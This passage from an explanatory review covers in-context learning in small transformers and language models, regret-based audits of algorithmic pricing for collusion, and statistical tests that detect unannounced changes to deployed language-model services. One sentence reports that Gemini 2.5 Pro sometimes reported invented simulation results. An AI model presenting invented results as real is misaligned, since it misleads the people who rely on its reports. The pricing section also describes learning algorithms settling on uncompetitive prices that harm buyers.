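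### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original tests on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. In the closest work, *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on multiple-choice questions. They told each model to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in the prompt, and recorded the probability of each option every time.

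The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property, but they don't guarantee it or good answers. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's settled probabilities favoured the right option 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked once. Starting the sequence with five answers from separate runs reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

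An early drift may not mean much. *Position* (2025) applied the test to networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions, and even these became slightly too confident over the first few made-up observations before stabilising. *Martingale Score* (2025) adapts the test to models that reason before stating a belief. If a model's initial belief predicts which way its reasoning will move that belief, the model is responding to its own opinion as well as to the evidence.

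Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared newer models directly with a Bayesian calculation. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave each model the exact probabilities that governed that world. The model chose experiments, saw the results and stated how likely each class was. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models were far off, and by the end they gave the correct class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal learner did.

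Three of the models could also reason in writing before answering, and when they did, their probabilities were almost exactly right. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal learner throughout. In a harder version, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and sometimes reported invented results. When it could run code, its probabilities were close to correct.

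The same model can therefore violate Bayes' rule or follow it, depending on whether it may write out its working, so a result from one setting may not hold in the other. But this experiment gave the models the rules of each world, so it tested whether they could calculate with known rules, not whether they could find a rule, as the prompts with film reviews require.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

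Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained their own networks, so they knew which tasks were new. The networks were small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In each of three settings, the researchers drew a number of tasks at random from a wider range and trained a network on those tasks alone:

- **Balls and urns.** The network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. Each task is an urn with its own mix of colours.
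- **Linear regression.** The network sees inputs and outputs that follow a noisy linear rule and predicts the output for a new input. Each task is a rule.
- **Classification.** The network sees items with labels, then a noisy copy of one of the items, and has to give its label. Each task is a pair of an item and a label.

They compared each network with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks and infers which one. The generalising predictor assumes that the current task could be any task in the wider range. The two predictors correspond closely to task recognition and task learning, respectively.

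An urn with two colours works like a bent coin. Suppose the training tasks were one coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time, while the wider range includes every possible coin. The generalising predictor is then the coin formula, and the two predictors give these probabilities of heads:

| Tosses so far | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 79% | 71% |
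| 80 heads, 20 tails | 80% | 79% |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 80% | 60% |

The memorising predictor gets close to the right answer sooner if the coin is one of the training coins. But if the coin is new and lands heads 60% of the time, its predictions settle on those for the 80% coin and stay wrong, however many more flips it is given.

Wurgaft and colleagues described each network as a mixture, in which the prediction is

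*w* × memorising prediction + (1 − *w*) × generalising prediction

In the last row of the table, a network that predicts 64% has a *w* of (64 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.2. The second row gives almost no information about *w* because the two predictors agree there. An observer who tests only familiar coins may see excellent predictions and still not know how the network would respond to a new one.

The researchers did not fit *w* separately for each network. They calculated it from how long the network had trained and on how many tasks:

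ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)) = *γ* × *N*^(1−*α*) × Δ*L* − ln 2 × (*K*ₘ^*β* − *K*ᵍ^*β*)

*N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks. *K*ₘ and *K*ᵍ measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors. The researchers estimated these complexities by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. Only *α*, *β* and *γ* were free to vary, and one set of values had to fit 11 training runs.

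According to this formula, a network starts with the generalising predictor, which is simpler, and moves towards the memorising one, which predicts its training data better. With few training tasks, the memorising predictor is not very complex and soon takes over. With a moderate number, the network generalises for a while and then loses the ability. With many, the switch to memorising can take so long that it never happens in practice, because the time needed grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks switched to memorising more readily.

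The mixture matched the networks' predictions closely, accounting for 97% of the variation on average in linear regression and performing similarly well in the other two settings. The researchers did not need to look at the weights, but they did need a list of the training tasks to build the memorising predictor. Nobody could write such a list for a commercial language model. The researchers fitted the mixture only to sequences from the training tasks and have not yet extended it to new tasks.

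### Four circuits inside a small transformer

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, compared this kind of behaviour with what happens inside the network. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols generated by Markov chains, in which the probability of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities, and the number of chains used in training measures task diversity.

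A network can generalise or memorise in this setting, and for either purpose it can use single symbols or pairs. A generalising network predicts from the sequence in front of it. It can count how often each symbol occurs or, better, how often each symbol has followed the present one. A memorising network uses the same counts to identify which training chain it is looking at, and then predicts from the table it has stored for that chain. The strategies appeared in an order that depended on the number of chains:

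| Chains in training | Strategies in order of appearance |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Generalising from single symbols, memorising with single symbols, memorising with pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalising from single symbols, generalising from pairs, memorising with pairs |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalising from single symbols, generalising from pairs |

The upper limit is an estimate, because networks near it take too long to start memorising.

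To find the circuit behind each strategy, the researchers cut the connections between parts of the network one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The circuit that generalises from pairs is called an induction head. Its first layer marks each symbol with the one before it. Its second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves the symbols that followed them.

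The circuit that memorises with pairs converts every neighbouring pair into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the whole sequence. The average, called a task vector, indicates which chain produced the sequence, and the last part of the network uses it to retrieve the right probabilities. When the researchers replaced the task vector from one chain's sequence with that from another, the network predicted as if it were reading a sequence from the other chain. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that this kind of transplant can also make a language model perform a task without any instructions or examples, although more complicated tasks have more spread-out representations.

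An observer could have learned most of this from the networks' predictions alone. Gibson and colleagues measured how far each network's predictions were from those of four ideal predictors, one for each strategy. The resulting map of strategies agreed well with a second map based on internal measurements. The two single-symbol strategies were the hardest to tell apart, because with many chains both predict nearly equal probabilities for all ten symbols.

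But more than one circuit can produce the same strategy. The researchers built a simplified network that could form task vectors but no induction head. It also learned to generalise almost perfectly when it was trained on enough chains and its task vector had about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of symbols. When they prevented the full transformer from forming an induction head, it still showed all four strategies, provided there was enough room for the task vector. An observer who sees near-perfect generalisation from pairs therefore cannot tell which circuit produced it, just as an observer could not tell the box that counted coin tosses from the box with the table.

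Networks trained on the same data can learn different strategies. Near the boundary of 94 chains, the researchers trained 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some soon formed an induction head, while others never did. The induction head competes with another circuit during training, and whichever gets ahead early suppresses the other. When the researchers slowed the growth of the induction head without changing the network's design, the boundary roughly doubled.

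### Whether to call it learning

Researchers still disagree about the name. In favour of "learning", Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that examples in a prompt have the same effect as a small change to a model's weights. As a simple case, suppose a part of the network multiplies its input by a weight of 3, and the examples raise that input from 2 to 4. The output is 12, which is also what a weight of 6 would produce from the original input. For a whole layer with weights *W*, an input *a* without the examples and an input *a* + *d* with them,

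*W*(*a* + *d*) = (*W* + Δ*W*)*a*, where Δ*W* = *W* *d* *a*ᵀ / (*a*ᵀ*a*)

This makes it harder to argue that only a change of weights counts as learning. But the algebra works for any text that alters the input, including examples that make the answers worse, so it cannot show that a model has learned something. The equivalent weights also depend on *a*, and therefore on the question that follows the examples, whereas a model whose weights had actually changed would use the same new weights for every question.

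The case against calling this "learning" is that the ability comes from training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, suggests that models acquire their problem-solving knowledge in training and have difficulty only in selecting the right answer from a huge number of possible outputs. On that view, examples mainly help with the selection. The book still says that learning can occur while a model is in use. Another textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the process "Learning, not Training" and compares its short duration to a loss of long-term memory. People also forget much of what they learn, so a short duration seems a poor reason not to call the process learning.

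The disagreement is partly about which set of policies to consider, as it was for the two boxes in the coin game. Agreeing on a set would not settle how a model will handle a task that was absent from its training. Whether the small transformers succeeded on such tasks could depend on the number of training tasks, the length of training and sometimes the random starting weights, so a general claim about language models is unlikely to be right for all of them. An observer can test a particular model by making up a rule, checking that the model cannot apply it without examples, and seeing whether examples help. Success is good evidence of task learning to the extent that the training text contained nothing like the rule.

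## Pricing algorithms and tests of adaptation from market records

Sellers seldom disclose their pricing software, and an outsider may have only a record of the prices they charged. The outsider usually can't make up a rule and test whether a seller learns it. Researchers have used price records to infer which sellers use algorithms and how the algorithms affect prices. Others have proposed audits that combine price and sales records to check whether a seller could have earned more by charging different prices.

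### Inferring that a seller uses an algorithm

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, looked for independent sellers on Amazon who used algorithms to set prices. They had no confirmed cases to check their results against. They assumed that an algorithm would base its price at least partly on other sellers' prices, so they searched for sellers whose prices followed someone else's.

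They recorded prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, over two periods that added up to about four months. For each seller of each product, they compared the seller's price with three targets: the lowest price among the other sellers, the second lowest, and Amazon's own price. They flagged a seller who met three criteria:

- The rank correlation with a target was at least 0.7. This measure is 1 if one price is always higher when the other is higher, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.
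- Unrelated prices would produce such a strong correlation by chance at most 5% of the time.
- The seller changed the price at least 20 times.

The method flagged 543 sellers, or 2.4% of the total. With a minimum of 10 price changes instead of 20, it flagged 918, so the count depends heavily on a cut-off that the researchers could not check. Over the longer recording period of 12 weeks, 20 changes average fewer than two a week, which a diligent person could make by hand. The method would also miss software that sets prices from the seller's own sales and ignores other sellers' prices.

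A seller can use an algorithm without adapting. On one product, Amazon appeared to match the lowest price when that price was above about $9 and to charge slightly more than the lowest price when it was below that. This is a fixed rule with a threshold, like a thermostat's.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to petrol prices in Germany after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, or when. Information about firms' pricing software is rarely available, as they had noted in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022).

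They therefore inferred adoption from structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a pattern such as the timing or size of a station's price changes. Suppose a station changes its price about five times a day until June and about nine times a day afterward. Two averages, one for each period, fit the record much better than a single average for the whole year. A test for a break can try every possible date and pick the one that improves the fit most.

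Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the inference. The inference is less certain for a single station, because a new manager could also change how often its price moves.

Stations may also have adopted the software because their local market was already changing, which would make a simple comparison of adopters with other stations misleading. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a headquarters is less likely to react to conditions at one station.

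The study found that adopting pricing software raised margins, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. If the software had only judged demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too, so the result suggests that the software weakened competition.

Higher margins do not show whether the software adapted. It might have learned that undercutting a rival starts a price war. Or it might have followed a fixed rule from the first day, such as matching every price cut within minutes, which makes cutting prices pointless for everyone. The timing of the increase is a clue because learning should take longer than applying a fixed rule. But a fixed rule could also raise margins slowly if rivals took time to stop undercutting.

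### Regret

An auditor who knows how much a seller sold can check whether its prices were the most profitable it could have charged. One measure is regret, the average profit per round that the seller missed by not charging the best single price throughout, assuming that charging it would not have changed rivals' prices or buyers' preferences.

Suppose a seller can charge 3 or 4 and always charges 4, at which it sells 0.5 units a round on average. At 3 it would have sold 0.8. Its regret depends on what each unit costs it:

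| Unit cost | Profit at 4 | Profit at 3 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The seller was right to charge 4 if its cost was above 1.33, so an auditor who does not know the cost cannot tell whether the price is too high.

Calibrated regret is a stricter measure. It takes each price the seller used and asks how much more the seller would have earned by charging something else on exactly those occasions. In symbols, it is the largest possible average of

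(*σ*(*p*) − *c*) × *x*(*σ*(*p*)) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*)

where *p* is the price in a round, *c* is the unit cost, *x* gives the quantity the seller would have sold at each price in that round, and *σ* is a rule that replaces each price with another.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example of why the stricter measure, calibrated regret, matters. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 a round, which is more than any single price would have earned, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, so it does have calibrated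 regret, which shows that it was declining to undercut Seller 2.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) proved in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the weaker measure can fail even when no seller has private information. If one seller uses a common kind of learning algorithm that favours whichever price has done best so far, a rival can steer it into charging high prices much of the time. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, and neither has ordinary regret in the long run.

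If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by switching from any of its prices to another, given how the others behave when it charges that price. Hartline and colleagues treat this as the definition of competitive behaviour.

### Auditing a seller's records

The 2024 paper turns this definition into an audit. Reading a seller's code may not help, because an algorithm can learn to keep prices high although nobody programmed it to. Testing it on simulated markets may miss the conditions under which it does so, just as random trials can miss the code of a lock. Hartline and colleagues instead propose to examine what the algorithm did while it was in use. For each round, the auditor needs

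- the price the seller charged,
- the quantity it sold at that price, and
- the probability with which its algorithm would have chosen each possible price.

The auditor does not need rivals' prices, but does need the quantities and the probabilities. Someone who only collects prices from a website has neither, so a regulator would have to require sellers to record both.

The auditor also has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Suppose the seller randomly charges a price of 3 in a tenth of rounds and 4 in the rest. To estimate average sales at 3, the auditor multiplies the sales in each round at 3 by ten, counts the rounds at 4 as zero, and averages over all rounds. If sales at 3 average 0.8, the estimate is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. A plain average of the rounds at 3 gives the same answer here, but it would be too low if the seller chose 3 more often on quiet days.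 Dividing the sales in each round at 3 by the probability of charging 3 in that round corrects for this.

The estimate is impossible if the seller never charges 3, and unreliable if it rarely does. The record has to contain enough variation, as with the operator whose marker sat on the target. The 2024 audit therefore requires every price to have some minimum probability in every round. A seller can usually meet this requirement by adding a few random prices. With ten possible prices and a minimum of 0.1% each, the seller would choose its price at random in 1% of rounds, raising its regret by at most 1% of the highest price.

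Since the auditor may not know the seller's cost, the audit uses plausible regret, which is the lowest calibrated regret over the range of costs the auditor considers possible. In the table above, a seller who always charges 4 has a plausible regret of 0.1 if its cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and 0 if its cost could be as high as 2.

The auditor chooses a target regret *r* and an acceptable risk of error *α*. With enough data, the audit guarantees that

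- a seller whose true calibrated regret is at most *r* passes with a probability of at least 1 − *α*, and
- a seller whose plausible regret is at least 2*r* fails with a probability of at least 1 − *α*.

It guarantees nothing about sellers in between. A sufficient number of rounds is

*T* = 2 × ln(2*k*²/*α*) × (*k* × *P*/*r*)² × (1/*m* + 1)²

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* is the highest of them and *m* is the smallest probability of any price. Take the seller who charges 3 in a tenth of rounds, and suppose the auditor knows that its cost is zero. Its regret is 0.36, because it misses 0.4 in nine rounds out of ten. To be 95% sure of failing it, the auditor would set *r* to 0.18 and need about 2.4 million rounds. At one round a minute, that would take more than four and a half years. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are large and recommend the method for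 online markets with very frequent sales.

### Prices the seller never tried

A seller may avoid some prices for harmless reasons, for example by always charging 2.99 and never 3.00. The 2025 audit therefore drops the requirement that every price must sometimes occur. It assumes only that raising a price never increases sales, so sales at an untried price cannot exceed sales at the nearest lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum of one unit a round. Pessimistic regret is the highest calibrated regret compatible with the data under these assumptions.

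Suppose the seller never charges 3. It might have sold a full unit at that price, so with zero cost its pessimistic regret is 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 1, although its true regret is 0.4. With a cost of 2, its pessimistic regret is zero, because a full unit at 3 would have earned no more profit than 0.5 units at 4. The auditor assumes the highest possible sales at prices the seller never charged, but uses whichever plausible cost gives the seller the lowest regret. Hartline and colleagues justify the assumption about sales by holding the seller responsible for providing enough evidence. They prove that no audit can be more lenient about missing data and still reliably fail sellers with high regret.

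The audit measures an algorithm's regret in the recorded run, not its average regret across possible runs, as the basis for judging the seller. There is a proof that no method can reliably estimate that average from the record of one run, however long it is. For example, a seller might secretly toss a coin before the first round to decide whether to run a competitive algorithm or a collusive one, and the record would show only the one that ran.

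Low regret is also not evidence that the seller adapts, since a seller that charged the best price from the start would have no regret. Regret that falls over time is better evidence, but it may fall because the market changed while the seller did not. For example, suppose a seller with no costs always charges 4. If a rival's price rise lifts sales at 4 from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves sales at 3 unchanged, the seller's regret can fall from 0.4 to zero.

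### Algorithms that appear to have higher costs

The 2024 paper stated that sellers could pass the test by acting as if their costs were higher than they are. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues showed by simulation that this can happen unintentionally.

The experiment used the market from the earlier example, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Both sellers set prices with a simple form of Q-learning, a model-free algorithm, in runs of a million rounds each. In most of the 100 runs, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, whereas the most profitable competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The algorithm treats the rewards from each price as following a stable pattern. This is wrong when the rival is learning too, and the resulting errors kept prices high.

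Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew the true cost but pass if the auditor thought the cost could be 0.3. The sellers' profits differed little between the high and competitive prices, so the auditor had to measure small amounts of regret. The formula requires about 2.5 quadrillion rounds to guarantee the verdict with 95% confidence, although fewer may be enough in practice.

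The researchers suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, and perhaps requiring pricing software to record the cost the seller entered. Past prices can also help. Chen and colleagues found a seller on Amazon that matched competitors' prices down to $12 but mostly charged up to 40% more. Unless that seller was willing to lose money, its cost was no higher than $12.

### High prices without threats

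*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection by showing that prices can stay high even when sellers pursue their own profit and don't threaten to punish price cuts. This holds even if one of the sellers uses a no-regret algorithm. Economists have usually held that high prices require either such threats or sellers who fail to pursue their own profit.

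In a simple version of their market, buyers will pay up to $1, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. Suppose, however, that Seller B charges 50 cents half the time and $1 the other half, at random, whatever Seller A does. Seller A uses a learning algorithm and has two sensible choices:

- At 49 cents it always makes the sale and earns 49 cents a round.
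- At 99 cents it makes the sale half the time and earns 49.5 cents a round.

Seller A therefore learns to charge 99 cents. Seller B makes the sale whenever it charges 50 cents, and so earns an average of 25 cents a round, far more than it would under ordinary competition. Buyers pay 74.5 cents on average. Seller A is just doing the best it can, and Seller B cannot be threatening anyone because it never reacts.

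Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, prices stay high and both sellers benefit. If the first seller's algorithm has no calibrated regret, the second can choose its prices with fixed probabilities, set so that neither seller would gain noticeably by switching to another algorithm.

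In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch Seller B. If Seller A charges 99 cents, Seller B could earn 98 cents a round instead of 25 by always charging 98 cents, so its regret is 73 cents a round. High prices cannot last if neither seller has calibrated regret. Hartline and colleagues add that their aim is to exclude high prices, whereas Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ask what causes them.

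The reply is correct, but it means that one seller's pass is weak evidence that its market is competitive. The regulator has to audit every important seller and have a good idea of their costs. It is also debatable what Seller B has done wrong. Its regret is high only because the calculation holds Seller A's price fixed. If Seller B charged 98 cents every time, Seller A would soon undercut it, so Seller B's random prices may serve its own interests well.

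Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, acknowledges that a seller who commits to high prices to get a rival to raise its own cannot be distinguished from one who charges high prices out of ignorance. He classifies both as uncompetitive and leaves open whether the first is colluding. The audit therefore detects prices that are not a best response to the market, whatever the seller's reason for charging them.

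### Audits and the law

U.S. courts generally require evidence of an explicit agreement before they find sellers liable for collusion. In 2024, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, which provides rent-setting software, alleging that landlords were using the software to share confidential information. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting the same year. In 2026, Hartline still described legal theory as focused on explicit agreements, which leaves high prices that sellers reach in other ways legal. The audit would need a new rule that makes it illegal to use an algorithm that fails. Hartline and colleagues argue that this rule would be fair because algorithms that can pass are readily available.

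A regulator with more access could query the algorithm directly. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) considers an auditor who can query sellers' frozen pricing policies. If each policy depends only on the last round's prices, the auditor can draw a point for every combination of prices and an arrow from each point to the combination the policies would choose next. The graph shows how the sellers would respond to a price cut, which a market record can't show if both sellers have always charged the same high price.

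Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested several measures of the graph's shape on policies that Q-learning had produced. Two of them were strongly correlated with a standard index of collusion based on profits. One measures the extent to which routes between points pass through a single point, and the other counts the arrows that lead into the combination where prices settle. The graph describes the policies only as they were when the auditor queried them, and the arrows can change if the sellers let their algorithms resume learning.

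## Deployed language models and the question of whether they change in use

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that adaptiveness means self-learning capabilities, which let a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same inputs may later give different results. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system that never learns after its release can still be an AI system under the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

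Many chatbots combine a model with fixed weights and a stored memory of the user. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe in February and gets one with chicken. In March she mentions that she is a vegetarian, and the software saves a note that it adds to the prompt in every later conversation. When she makes the same request in April, she gets a recipe with lentils. The guidelines' paragraphs on adaptiveness do not mention stored memory, so the following analysis of whether this chatbot fits their description is only an interpretation of their wording.

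The part about the same inputs fits if the input is the message the user types. The saved note plausibly belongs to the system, since the Act defines a system, not a model, and the guidelines count storage devices among a machine's components. But if the input is everything the model receives, the note has changed it, and the inputs are no longer the same.

The "self-learning" condition is harder to satisfy. A web shop that remembers a postcode also shows new delivery dates for the same order, but few people would say that it learns. The guidelines describe self-learning as learning automatically, discovering new patterns, or identifying relationships in data beyond the original training. A memory that copies down "vegetarian" hardly does that, while one that infers from a hundred conversations that the user prefers short answers fits the description better. On this reading, some chatbots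 with memory show adaptiveness after deployment and others don't, although none of their weights change. The answer matters little for deciding whether a chatbot is an AI system, since adaptiveness is optional.

### Five reasons for a different answer

The user with the lentil recipe cannot tell from the two answers why they differ. There are at least five possible causes:

| Cause | What happens | What an observer would see |
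|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The software picks each word partly at random | Answers vary within a day, but their frequencies stay the same |
| Provider's update | The provider retrains the model or changes its instructions or filters | Frequencies shift in every account |
| Substituted model | A different model answers under the same name | Frequencies shift in every account, often by more |
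| Stored memory | The software adds saved notes to the prompt | Frequencies shift only in accounts with such notes |
| Learning from use | Users' conversations become training data | Frequencies shift in every account, in a direction that depends on what users wrote |

Providers publish too little for outsiders to distinguish these causes by reading alone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models to developers. All nine gave their models dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. None of the nine published anything that would let an outsider check that the model answering requests is the one described in the company's safety reports. Observers therefore have to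 rely on the models' answers.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June, only long enough for a bare "No".

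These figures come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. The first version of the study used only primes, and on those GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that only the model's default answer had changed. In its test on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version checked for factors, even when it listed the factors to check. On a test containing only primes, a switch from one guess to the other looks like a collapse in accuracy.

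The revised test does not fully address this criticism. The critics had excluded every composite number with a prime factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About 82% of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only for those factors and otherwise output "prime" would score about 91% on the revised test and 50% on an equal mixture of primes and the critics' composites. The March version's 84% may therefore reflect a simple check for small factors and a tendency to output "prime".

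The June answers no longer included even that simple check and called almost every number composite. But the June version had also stopped writing out its steps, so it may have kept an ability that the prompt no longer brought out, like the rats that showed their knowledge of the maze only when there was food. To show that the ability was lost, an observer would have to try other prompts and find that none of them worked. The critics found a similar problem in the programming task. The June version tended to add text around its code, and the study counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code was right.

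The comparison shows that the response to the same input changed. OpenAI offered the two versions under separate names, so the cause was an update. The comparison is not evidence that either version learned from its users.

### Comparing two sets of answers

When the provider does not announce a change, an observer has to find it among the random variation in the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. One sample of answers comes from a reference, such as a copy of the model that the observer runs, or the same service a month earlier. The other comes from the service today. The test works as follows:

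1. Send the same prompts to both, several times each.
2. For each prompt, compare the answers in pairs. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. Calculate the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average within the service's sample, minus twice the average between the two.
4. Shuffle the answers between the samples many times and repeat the calculation. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, conclude that the two sources differ.

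For example, suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the reference returns "yes" 90% of the time and the service 50%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two service answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.5. The score is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the service also returned "yes" 90% of the time, the score would be 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.82 = 0. Random sampling makes individual answers differ but does not raise the expected score.

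In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected a change 77% of the time. The changes included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adjusts word choice so that the provider can later identify the text. The test also detected extra training on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

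Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. The companies claimed that each service ran one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. Using tests that cost less than a dollar each, they found that 11 of the 31 services gave answers with a different distribution from those of the original models. Some differed as much as a completely different model would have.

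A positive result does not prove that a company swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large differences between copies of the same model running on different software. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that in tests with a single reference configuration, an honest provider that changes its set-up looks like one that substitutes a model. Negative results can also mislead. In the 2025 study's experiments, the test's chance of detecting quantization in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%.

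Other researchers have changed what the test compares. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that ranks one answer from the service among about 100 from a trusted copy. If the service and the copy draw answers from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model with access to software tools chooses each one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that most such methods check whether one model has been substituted for another, whereas many users need to know whether a service's configuration has changed since last month under the same name.

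### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

An observer who wants to notice an unannounced change soon after it happens has to repeat the test every day or hour, which becomes expensive if the test uses long answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test for services that report the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. The test sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The reported probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed, partly because a service processes many users' requests together and the mix slightly affects the calculation, so the test compares averages over many requests.

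They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed case than to an unchanged one, was 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the test of Gao and colleagues and 0.5 for guessing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with the new method and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked four companies about some of the earlier cases. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only on services that report probabilities, which made up 23% of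 those the researchers could reach through one large gateway.

A later method needs only the words. In Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, the observer looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the likeliest reply. A model gives each token a score, and the odds between two tokens are

e^((*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the scores and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness. If the scores are equal, each token appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update then raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1 the odds become 1.01 to 1, which nobody would notice. At 0.001 they become about 22,000 to 1, and one of the two replies practically disappears.

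With a single border input, three identical requests would return the same reply a quarter of the time even if the model had not changed. The researchers reduced false alarms by using five border inputs where possible and counting only shifts that lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight changes. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The other seven are unconfirmed, though two may be related to another entry in the same changelog.

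A test based on one-word replies can detect a change without showing whether it matters. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured something that users would care about. Language models received a pitch for a new company and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each study, while the founder's name and university varied. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and through the same access route a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. An employer or investor still relying on the first audit would therefore have overestimated the bias.

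### Matched accounts with different histories

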